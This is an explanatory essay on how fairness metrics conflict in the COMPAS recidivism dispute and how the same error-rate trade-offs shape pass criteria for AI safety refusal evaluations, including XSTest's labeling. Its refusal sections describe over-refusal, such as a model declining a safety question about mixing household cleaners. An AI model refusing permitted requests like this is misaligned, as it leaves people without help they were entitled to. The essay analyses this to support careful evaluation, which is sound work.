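# Conflicting fairness metrics and value choices in the pass criteria of AI safety evaluations

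## The COMPAS dispute and what it shares with safety evaluation

A fairness metric is a statistic for checking whether a predictive tool treats groups of people alike. Researchers have proposed many, and two of them can support opposite conclusions from the same records. The best-known example concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. In *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 article for the American news organisation ProPublica, Julia Angwin and three colleagues called COMPAS biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sells the program, rejected the charge that July. Both sides used the same records and calculated their statistics correctly.

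People who test AI language models for safety face a similar difficulty. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests. Testers can count how often a model refuses requests it should have answered, and how often it gives harmful help it should have refused. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, so somebody has to decide how much of each is tolerable. The COMPAS figures are a convenient example of how such a decision becomes part of a statistic, because they are public and small enough to check by hand.

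### The scores and the records

Northpointe derives its scores from the answers to 137 questions, some given by defendants and the rest taken from criminal records. The company does not disclose the formula, although it told ProPublica shortly before publication that the factors include education and employment. Scores range from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

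Broward County, Florida, began using COMPAS in 2008, according to *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019). The pretrial services division of the county sheriff's office gives the scores to judges, who consider them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Each defendant gets at least three scores, for general recidivism (committing a new crime of any kind), violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. Most of the dispute has been about the general recidivism score.

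ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75 percent of 400 randomly chosen cases. They looked for a new arrest within two years, the period Northpointe's guide gives for the score, and did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. An arrest is an imperfect stand-in for an offence, since the police never learn of many crimes. The reporters had a full two years of information for 7,214 people.

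COMPAS has ten scores and three categories, but calculating an error rate requires two groups, people the tool flags and people it does not. ProPublica counted everyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

### The two-by-two table

With two predictions and two outcomes, every defendant falls into one of four cells. These are ProPublica's counts for black defendants:

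| Black defendants | Score 1–4 (not flagged) | Score 5–10 (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest in two years | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest in two years | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property the tool is meant to predict. Here it is 1,901 out of 3,696, or 51 percent. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the tool wrongly flags. COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 people with no new arrest, or 45 percent. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the tool misses. COMPAS missed 532 of the 1,901 people who were arrested again, or 28 percent. Both error rates are calculated within a row of the table, so each is a share of people with the same outcome.

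The positive predictive value is calculated from a column instead. It is the share of flagged people who are actual positives, which is 1,369 of 2,174, or 63 percent.

The same sums for the 2,454 white defendants complete the comparison:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
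| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

The published percentages agree with the counts, apart from small differences of rounding and sample. Hamilton gives the false positive rate for white defendants as 24 percent and ProPublica's method paper gives 23; the unrounded value is 23.45. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the same base rates of 51 and 39 percent. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a more serious problem with how ProPublica had assembled the two-year datasets. If such an error changes a sample's base rate, which is the proportion of reoffenders, it also changes the predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates are less affected, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

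A score is calibrated if it corresponds to the same actual rate of the outcome in every group. To test this, one ignores the cutoff and compares the groups at each score, or at least within each risk category. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica published by Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp in September 2016, made this comparison. It found new arrests among 29 percent of white and 35 percent of black defendants in the low category, 53 and 56 percent in the medium category, and 73 and 75 percent in the high category. COMPAS is therefore roughly calibrated for general recidivism. The match is looser for violent crime, where 38 percent of white and 47 percent of black defendants in the high category had a new arrest.

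Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values at a given cutoff, because the mix of scores above the cutoff may differ between groups. The mix did differ in Broward County. In the somewhat smaller sample that Flores and colleagues used, 46 percent of the flagged black defendants were in the high category, compared with 32 percent of the flagged white defendants. By their counts, this difference accounts for about half of the gap in predictive value.

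Hamilton uses "calibration" in yet another sense. She compares the share of a group that COMPAS flagged with the share that had a new arrest. COMPAS flagged 58 percent of black defendants, and 52 percent had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 33 and 39 percent. She concludes that the tool is calibrated for neither group. Readers have to check which sense an author means.

### Why both claims were true

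ProPublica based its claim on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged (45 percent against 23). Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score (48 percent against 28). In Northpointe's reply, William Dieterich and colleagues focused on predictive value. Of the defendants who were flagged, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag was about equally predictive for both groups, and if anything slightly more so for black defendants.

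ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly but used different denominators. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black and 349 white defendants. ProPublica divided those numbers by all defendants in each group who had no new arrest, and got 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white ones. Northpointe divided them by all flagged defendants in each group, and got 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white ones, which reverses the order of the two groups. Chouldechova and others later proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

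A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. A judge facing a flagged defendant needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged defendants who go on to reoffend. Northpointe argued from the judge's position that the error rates ProPublica used are "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", since the practitioner cannot know at the time of scoring who will reoffend.

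This is hard to dispute as a description of the judge's situation, but it does not settle which number a county should look at two years later, when it knows the outcomes and is reviewing whom the tool's mistakes have harmed. ProPublica reviewed the company's argument and stood by its findings, pointing again to the racial difference among the roughly 40 percent of predictions that were wrong.

Some philosophers would side with Northpointe at least in part. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He also objects that people who speak of a "tradeoff" between the two metrics assume that both capture something important. This is an ethical argument, so more data from Broward County could not resolve it.

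Neither party presented its metric as a choice that needed an ethical argument. ProPublica's headline stated as a finding that the software was biased against blacks. Northpointe, which took the name equivant in 2017, treated the dispute as a matter of competence. In its *Response to ProPublica*, which it still hosts, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and refers to the correct use of statistics.

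Hamilton examined the exchange with critical discourse analysis, which studies how speakers use wording to gain authority. Northpointe called the false positive and false negative rates "Model Errors" and the complements of the predictive values "Target Population Errors", capitalised as if they were standard terms. Hamilton could not find either term in the company's earlier public documents. She also found that the company contradicted itself. It dismissed ProPublica's error rates as the wrong statistics, yet it defended COMPAS with the "area under the curve", a measure of accuracy computed from the same rates. In its 2017 practitioner's guide, it also cited similar error rates across groups in a Californian county as evidence that COMPAS was fair.

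She gives most of her attention to Northpointe's wording because, she explains, the company had a product to protect. But she holds both parties responsible for selecting the definitions of fairness that suited them. Her own calculations gave mixed results. When she used all ten scores, black defendants had slightly higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants with the same score, so COMPAS underestimated their risk a little and favoured them on this test. By several other measures, it disadvantaged them.

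She also faults Northpointe for calling the gap in predictive value slight without testing it, and reports that the gap is statistically significant (p < .01) in her sample of 5,278 people. The same test gives a p value of about .05 on ProPublica's larger table, so her result is weak evidence either way.

### The criminologists' reply and the choice of cutoff

Flores and colleagues went further than Northpointe and accused ProPublica of failing to test for bias at all. They wrote that educational and psychological testing already has accepted standards, under which a test is biased if the strength or form of its relation to the outcome differs between groups. By this standard, they found no bias in COMPAS. A randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one about 69 percent of the time among white defendants and 70 percent among black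 defendants. A one-point increase in the score was also associated with about the same increase in the odds of arrest in both groups. On this view, higher average scores for black defendants are not a sign of bias if black defendants are also arrested at higher rates.

The standards show that one profession, psychology, has settled on a family of metrics close to calibration. That carries some weight because psychologists have long experience with tests that decide people's prospects. But their choice does not change the false positive rates, and it will not persuade someone who thinks that innocent people in two groups should be equally likely to be flagged.

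They also object that Northpointe developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, while Broward County was using it on people awaiting trial. They consider this enough by itself to discredit ProPublica's study. But their own reanalysis and Northpointe's reply use the same pretrial defendants, so the objection would count against all three, which they don't seem to have intended.

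Their complaint about the cutoff is more telling. COMPAS sorts people into three categories, and ProPublica merged the medium category with the high one. The recommended practice, according to Flores and colleagues, is to run the numbers twice, once with the medium category on each side of the line. They did so:

| Measure | Medium and high flagged: black | Medium and high flagged: white | Only high flagged: black | Only high flagged: white |
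|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 59% | 75% | 73% |

With the stricter cutoff, far fewer people are wrongly flagged, but far more reoffenders are missed. Flores and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt ProPublica's conclusion, but the table gives that doubt little support. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, while the ratio grows from about two to one to about three to one. ProPublica had run the stricter version itself and reported a threefold difference, 16 percent against 5. Chouldechova found imbalanced error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. Moving the cutoff changes the size of the disparity, and whether the disparity seems to get better or worse depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

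The objection does show that the cutoff was a choice. Flores and colleagues note that some people would prefer the stricter line because it puts fewer individuals in the high-risk group, while others, with a low tolerance for crime and victimization, would prefer the looser one. Chouldechova adds that agencies tend to want tools that treat a missed reoffender as a more serious error than a wrong flag, and she cites estimates that it is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious. Anyone who picks 5 or 8 as the cutoff is taking a position on how much more serious it is, even if they don't state it.

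### The same table for refusals

The safety evaluations discussed here start with a set of test requests, which evaluators write themselves or collect from real use. Evaluators label each request as one a model should answer or one it should refuse, then send the requests to the model and sort the responses. Because a set often contains hundreds or thousands of requests, they commonly use a judge model, a second language model that classifies each response as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer.

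The four cells return, with a refusal in the place of a flag:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Label: should answer | Correct | Over-refusal (false positive) |
| Label: should refuse | Under-refusal, if the answer is harmful (false negative) | Correct |

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners they should never mix, and the model declines because the topic involves toxic fumes. This is over-refusal, because the person wanted to avoid an accident and got no help. Under-refusal, which many authors call harmful compliance, is the opposite mistake. For example, someone asks for a text message that poses as a bank to trick a stranger into giving up a password, and the model writes it. Over-refusal affects the person who made the request, while under-refusal usually affects someone outside the conversation.

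Both parts of the COMPAS argument apply to safety evaluations. A user with a legitimate question is in the defendant's position and cares about the over-refusal rate. A moderator reviewing a log of refusals is in the judge's position and wants to know what share of the refused requests were really harmful. That share depends on the base rate of harmful requests, which the evaluators set when they build a test set. If half of the test requests are harmful, a refusal in the test will be right far more often than a refusal by the same model in ordinary use, where harmful requests are presumably a small minority.

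The medium category also has a counterpart in safety evaluation. A model asked for the fake bank message might decline to write it and explain how people can recognise such messages. A judge model could class that response as a refusal or as a safe answer, and an evaluator who wants only two categories has to put it in one of them.

Safety evaluations differ from the Broward County case in where their labels come from. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about almost everything else, but they agreed on who had been arrested, because that was in the county's records. No later event shows whether a model should have answered a question about cleaning products. The evaluators decided that beforehand, when they wrote the label, and other evaluators might have decided differently.

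The last element is the pass mark, the threshold a system must meet to pass. In a hypothetical set of 400 requests, 200 are labeled as requests to answer and 200 as requests to refuse. The model refuses 18 of the requests it should answer, an over-refusal rate of 9 percent, and gives harmful answers to 6 of those it should refuse, an under-refusal rate of 3 percent. It passes if the evaluator requires only that under-refusal be 5 percent or less, but fails if the evaluator applies that limit to both error rates.

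## Testing whether two criteria can both be met

An evaluator who wants a system to meet two criteria should first find out whether any system can meet both. Sometimes none can, as Chouldechova found with the COMPAS data from Broward County. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general give them the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate. Her proof takes a few lines of algebra, and anyone can repeat it with the county's figures.

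### How the base rate connects the error rates

A group has N people and base rate p. PPV is its positive predictive value, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate.

1. The group contains pN people who reoffend. The tool flags all of them except the share FNR, so the number of correct flags is pN × (1 − FNR).
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.60 this is 0.40/0.60, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
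3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. The N cancels.

The result is Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate enters only through p/(1 − p), which is the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender, or the odds of reoffending. These are the three factors for Broward County:

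| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p) | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged, 1 − FNR | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The products equal the observed rates exactly because the identity only rearranges the same four cells, so the match is not evidence of anything. The false positive rate for black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in the odds of reoffending alone would make it 1.63 times as high. COMPAS also flags a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and its slightly better predictive value for black defendants multiplies it by 0.85.

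Now suppose that Northpointe had built a tool with a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the false positive rates would be:

- Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 = 0.45
- White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 = 0.28

The gap of 17 percentage points comes entirely from the base rates, since everything else in the two lines is the same. A designer could equalise the error rates instead. If both groups had an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.35, the PPV would be 69 percent for black defendants and 58 percent for white ones, so a judge would have to trust a flag less when the defendant was white. Once a group's base rate is fixed, two of its FPR, FNR and PPV determine the third.

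A more accurate tool would narrow the gap. With a PPV of 0.90 and an FNR of 0.10 in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 10.4 and 6.4 percent, a difference of 4 points. But the first rate is still 1.63 times the second. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the ratio of the false positive rates always equals the ratio of the odds, however accurate the tool is, unless it produces no false positives.

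The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if PPV is 1, because then nobody is wrongly flagged and the FPR is zero in both groups. This second exception is usually called "perfect prediction", but it also covers some imperfect tools. A tool that never flagged anyone wrongly but missed 35 percent of reoffenders in each group would satisfy all three equalities at any base rates. However, 27 percent of the black defendants and 18 percent of the white defendants it did not flag would reoffend, so a low score would correspond to a different risk in each group.

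### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that leaves no such gap. They considered tools that sort people into bins and give everyone in a bin the same score, which is meant as a probability. They asked for three things:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each bin, the share of people who are actual positives equals the score, in each group separately. If the score is 0.7, then 70 percent of the black defendants and 70 percent of the white defendants in that bin reoffend.
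- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the counterparts of equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. By the theorem, a tool can satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is perfect, meaning the available information determines every person's outcome, or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but it would be useless.

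The proof starts from calibration. If 70 people out of 100 in a bin with score 0.7 reoffend, the scores in that bin add up to 70, the number of reoffenders. Adding up all the bins, a group's total score equals its total number of reoffenders. Now let x be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives:

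(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

This equation gives each group a straight line whose slope is the group's odds of reoffending. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so a solution must lie on both lines. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them is a solution. Otherwise, they cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. For example, at Broward County's base rates, if reoffenders in both groups had an average score of 0.60, non-reoffenders would average 0.42 among black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants.

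The argument applies to scores produced by any method, including a human judge's estimates and the scores of tools that take race into account. A yes-or-no flag is the special case with two bins. Calibration must hold in the low bin too, so the tool that never flags wrongly but misses a third of reoffenders fails the test.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result. If a tool comes close to satisfying all three conditions, then either its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. As the allowed deviation from the conditions shrinks to zero, so does the allowed distance from perfect prediction or equal base rates. The result doesn't settle how large that distance can be for deviations that people would accept in practice.

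### Accepting small differences

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) accept the theorems but doubt that they matter much in practice, because few practitioners insist on exact equality. A difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use.

They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that are possible for two groups. When they allowed no difference between the groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all at equal base rates. When they allowed a difference of up to 10 points, they found 199,314. When they allowed up to 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both base rates were near 50 percent.

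They then looked for solutions in five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, the grades of Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and the American Community Survey. These gave 16 outcomes to predict and 32 pairs, each matching an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. Only 3 of the 32 pairs had no solution at all. One was the Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rate was 27 percent for rural pupils and 9 percent for urban ones. For travel time in the American data, the gap in base rates between racial groups was larger, at 21 points, but the rates were nearer 50 percent. Solutions existed there when the tool selected between 5 and 55 percent of people.

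Bell and colleagues used an optimisation program, which had access to the real outcomes, to search for a set of people whose selection would meet the three criteria. They did not train a model to predict any of these outcomes. If such a set exists, some function could in principle pick it out, but a real tool would have to do so using only the information it has beforehand. The count of 29 out of 32 therefore does not show that a real tool could meet the criteria, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is the next problem.

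With Broward County's base rates, a tool could have false positive rates of 28 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white ones, false negative rates of 50 and 45 percent, and predictive values of 65 and 60 percent. All three differences are within 5 points, so the base rates alone don't rule out near-equality on all three measures. But at a cutoff of 5, the false negative rates of COMPAS are 20 points apart. To bring them within 5 points with the same scores, the county would have to use a higher cutoff for black defendants than for white ones, and many people would object to that as unfair.

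Evaluators also have to choose the margin, and Bell and colleagues recommend deciding it in advance with the people affected. The result can depend on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. The more accurate tool described earlier has false positive rates of 10.4 percent for black defendants and 6.4 percent for white defendants. It passes a 5-point limit, but an innocent black defendant is still 1.63 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent white one.

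Another option is to replace calibration with a weaker criterion. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose one called Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates outside trivial cases. Someone who values calibration would still have to decide whether Spanning preserves enough of it.

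### Objections to using error rates

Other critics accept that the criteria conflict but argue that one of them does not measure fairness. If they are right, the conflict does not force a choice between two kinds of fairness.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, a problem they call infra-marginality. Suppose two groups of 100 people both have a base rate of 50 percent. In group A, half the people have an 80 percent risk of reoffending and half have a 20 percent risk. In group B, the risks are 60 and 40 percent. A tool estimates every risk exactly and flags anyone above 50 percent, which is 50 people in each group. In group A, the tool flags 10 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20 percent. In group B, it flags 20 of 50, a rate of 40 percent. The rates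 differ even though the base rates are equal, the risk estimates are accurate, and the cutoff is the same for everyone.

To equalise the rates, the tool would have to flag some people in group A whose risk is 20 percent, or clear some in group B whose risk is 60 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this harmful to members of both groups. They usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone.

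The example assumes that the risks in group B really are that close to 50 percent. They might only look that way because the tool's questions don't distinguish well between members of group B, in which case the higher error rate is a sign of a fixable fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a similar view, held by the philosophers Lazar and Stone, that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss to others. Checking calibration would not reveal the fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves point out that a bank could turn down creditworthy minority applicants by scoring them only on their neighbourhood, and that these scores could still be calibrated.

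Long argues against requiring equal false positive rates with the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80 percent of the Bs are correct in both sections. The false positive rate, which is the share of students deserving an A who get a B, is 10 percent in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40 percent in section 2 (4 of 10). A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long thinks it would be absurd for him to complain that the grading was unfair to section 2, since the teacher used the same rubric for everyone.

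In this example, an A is correct 90 percent of the time in section 1 but only 60 percent in section 2, so the grades are calibrated for Bs but not for As. If the teacher used the same rubric in both sections, the A papers in section 2 must have looked more like B papers than the A papers in section 1 did. This is another case of infra-marginality, and whether it excuses the teacher depends on why the A papers in section 2 were harder to recognise.

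Long has another argument that does not depend on the classroom. When a calibrated tool is applied to groups with different base rates, equalising false positive rates requires different cutoffs, whatever the flag is used for. Suppose a county paid a cash benefit to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would still require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so some would be refused money that white defendants with the same risk received. Long accepts different cutoffs when a mistake does more harm to one group than to another, which he thinks may be true of pretrial detention. The difference in harm then justifies the different cutoffs, regardless of the base rates.

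Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven proposed criteria and concludes that only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness. He argues that a plainly fair and optimal predictor can violate all the others, even when base rates are equal. He separates this claim about predictions from the question of whether people use them fairly. Part of his argument uses coin flips. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises the reply that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

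The best-known defence of error rates in this debate comes from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The difference might mean that someone has given less weight to the interests of innocent black defendants, but it need not. In the classroom example, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, although the teacher had no preference between the sections. Hedden notes that Hellman treats unequal ratios as potential evidence of unfairness, without claiming that fairness requires them to be equal. He also accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness, so their views are closer than their conclusions suggest. It seems more defensible to treat a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness or as noise.

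More recent philosophy has not settled the dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) have developed the ratio into a test of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group, again treating a difference as preliminary evidence. Hu (2025) argues against calibration, the criterion that Long and Hedden keep. A score that is calibrated for black and white defendants, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. Hu concludes that a calibrated score does not mean the same thing for everyone. If Hu is right, the case for calibration as the one criterion that fairness requires is much weaker.

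These objections concern what people may conclude from the mathematics, not the mathematics itself. Green and Hu had already warned in 2018 that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

### Three kinds of conflict

For any two criteria, one can ask how accurate a system would have to be to satisfy both. There are three possible answers:

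| Kind of conflict | Accuracy needed to satisfy both criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Perfect, or no accuracy is enough | Calibration and equal average scores for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders, at different base rates |
| Accuracy | Better than the present system, but short of perfect | At most 5 percent wrong refusals and at most 5 percent harmful answers |
| Aims | No answer, because people disagree about which results are correct | Two evaluators who label the same request differently |

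To find an arithmetic conflict, one writes both criteria in terms of the same table, fixes the base rates and checks whether any numbers satisfy both. Some arithmetic conflicts remain even when prediction is perfect. A county could not have COMPAS flag equal shares of both groups and also make no mistakes, because a tool that made no mistakes would flag 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white ones. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite a theorem that if a tool flags equal shares of two groups, the groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which here is 12 percentage points.

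Criteria that cannot all be met exactly can sometimes be met within a margin, depending on the tool's accuracy. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can exactly satisfy the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, but one that is accurate enough may satisfy them to within 5 points.

Dai and Xiao instead distinguish conflicts between measures of one ideal, such as fairness, from conflicts between separate ideals, such as accuracy and privacy. They recommend keeping conflicting metrics, because each represents a view that some people hold, and deciding how much inconsistency to tolerate. This is good advice about what to measure and publish, but a pass criterion that demands exact equality on incompatible metrics will fail every system that anyone is likely to build.

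Greater accuracy is not always available either. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026), a preprint, identifies sources of disparity other than clashing metrics. If outcomes in one group are so unpredictable that even the best possible rule errs in 20 percent of that group's cases, any rule with equal error rates for that group and everyone else must err in at least 20 percent of all cases. Equalizing the rates may then mean making more errors than necessary in the group that is easier to predict. A model may also be too simple to capture the patterns in one group, however much data it has. Than adds that learning from limited data creates disparity even when a perfect rule exists, but the main bound offered for this is weak. It puts the worst-case average ratio between the groups' errors at one quarter or more, which allows a ratio of 1, meaning equal errors.

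Over-refusal and under-refusal conflict only at a given level of accuracy. The two rates come from different rows of the table, and neither mathematically constrains the other. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 18 of the 200 requests it should have answered, but it could have given anywhere from 0 to 200 harmful answers to the other 200. It is arithmetically possible for both error rates to be zero.

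In practice, reducing one rate often raises the other because it is easier to make a model more cautious than to make it better at telling requests apart. With invented figures for the same 400 requests, the choices might look like this:

| | Wrong refusals (of 200) | Harmful answers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Present model | 18 (9%) | 6 (3%) |
| Same model, more cautious | 32 (16%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| Same model, less cautious | 8 (4%) | 14 (7%) |
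| More accurate model | 8 (4%) | 4 (2%) |

If the limit is 5 percent for both errors, the present model fails at every setting shown here, but the more accurate model passes. Meeting both limits is therefore difficult but possible. A more accurate but still imperfect model would not remove the conflict in the fairness theorem, because the theorem holds for every imperfect predictor. The theorem becomes relevant to refusals when someone compares them across groups of users.

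Accuracy still has a limit in ordinary use. Someone locked out of their own house and a burglar may both ask in the same words how to open a certain lock. If the model knows nothing else about them, it has to answer both or refuse both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A test set hides this difficulty because each request in it has a single label.

Aims can conflict because evaluators label the same requests differently. Suppose that a model refuses 200 of 400 requests and answers the other 200, and the first evaluator agrees with every decision. A second evaluator thinks that 20 of the refused requests were harmless. By the second evaluator's labels, 220 requests were harmless and the model wrongly refused 20 of them, an over-refusal rate of 9 percent. If the model were changed to answer those 20, and the first evaluator considered the new answers harmful, its under-refusal rate by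 the first evaluator's labels would be 10 percent. Making the model more accurate cannot satisfy both evaluators, because they disagree about which requests an accurate model would refuse.

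## Deciding which requests should be refused

Evaluators must decide which requests a model should answer before they can count its wrong refusals. Similarly, counting the false positives of COMPAS required first deciding who had reoffended. ProPublica and Northpointe both used new arrests as the label for reoffending, so flaws in the arrest records would have affected both sets of figures.

### How a biased label changes the metrics

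Police may learn of a larger share of offences in some groups than in others. Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each and that 500 people in each group reoffend. A tool flags 350 of the reoffenders and 150 of the others in each group, so it treats the groups identically. The police then arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in group A but only 60 percent of those in group B. They arrest no innocent people, and a flag makes an arrest neither more nor less likely. A reviewer with access only to the arrest records would get these results:

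| Measure | True value in both groups | Group A, from arrests | Group B, from arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 37% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 56% | 42% |

Every reoffender whom the police miss is recorded as not having reoffended, so if the tool flagged that person, the correct flag is counted as a false positive. Group B has more such people, so the tool seems harsher on group B, although the police arrest people in group A more readily. The tool also seems badly calibrated, because 56 percent of flagged people are arrested in one group and 42 percent in the other.

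Only the false negative rate is correct, and that assumes flags do not affect arrests. If officers watched flagged people more closely, it would be wrong too. The reviewer could not discover the problem by trying another metric, since all the metrics use the same labels.

Whereas an arrest record reports an event, the label on a request to a language model is partly a prediction of how much an answer would help someone do harm, and partly a judgement of how much risk is acceptable in order to help everyone else who might ask. Two evaluators could therefore agree on all the facts and still choose different labels.

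### How refusal test sets get their labels

Test designers can avoid disputes by writing requests that almost everyone would label the same way. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe requests written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a dangerous one. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process, where it means stopping a computer program. Others are about crimes in video games or the private details of fictional characters.

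They then changed as few words as possible to make 200 unsafe counterparts, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse both requests, while a model that answers everything will pass on all the safe requests and fail on all the unsafe ones.

The people who wrote the requests in XSTest also labeled them as safe or unsafe. Röttger and colleagues call the safe requests clearly safe and say that models should refuse the unsafe ones in most applications, which allows for exceptions. Three of them also classified the models' responses. Two people checked each response, and they agreed on whether it was a refusal in 94 to 98 percent of cases. These figures do not measure agreement on whether the requests were safe.

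Some of XSTest's labels are still debatable. In *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) cite a nonsense question about why Muslims can't live on Mars. XSTest counts it as safe, but the researchers think it could still offend people. Most of the labels are hard to dispute, though, which makes the test easy. By 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the safe requests properly.

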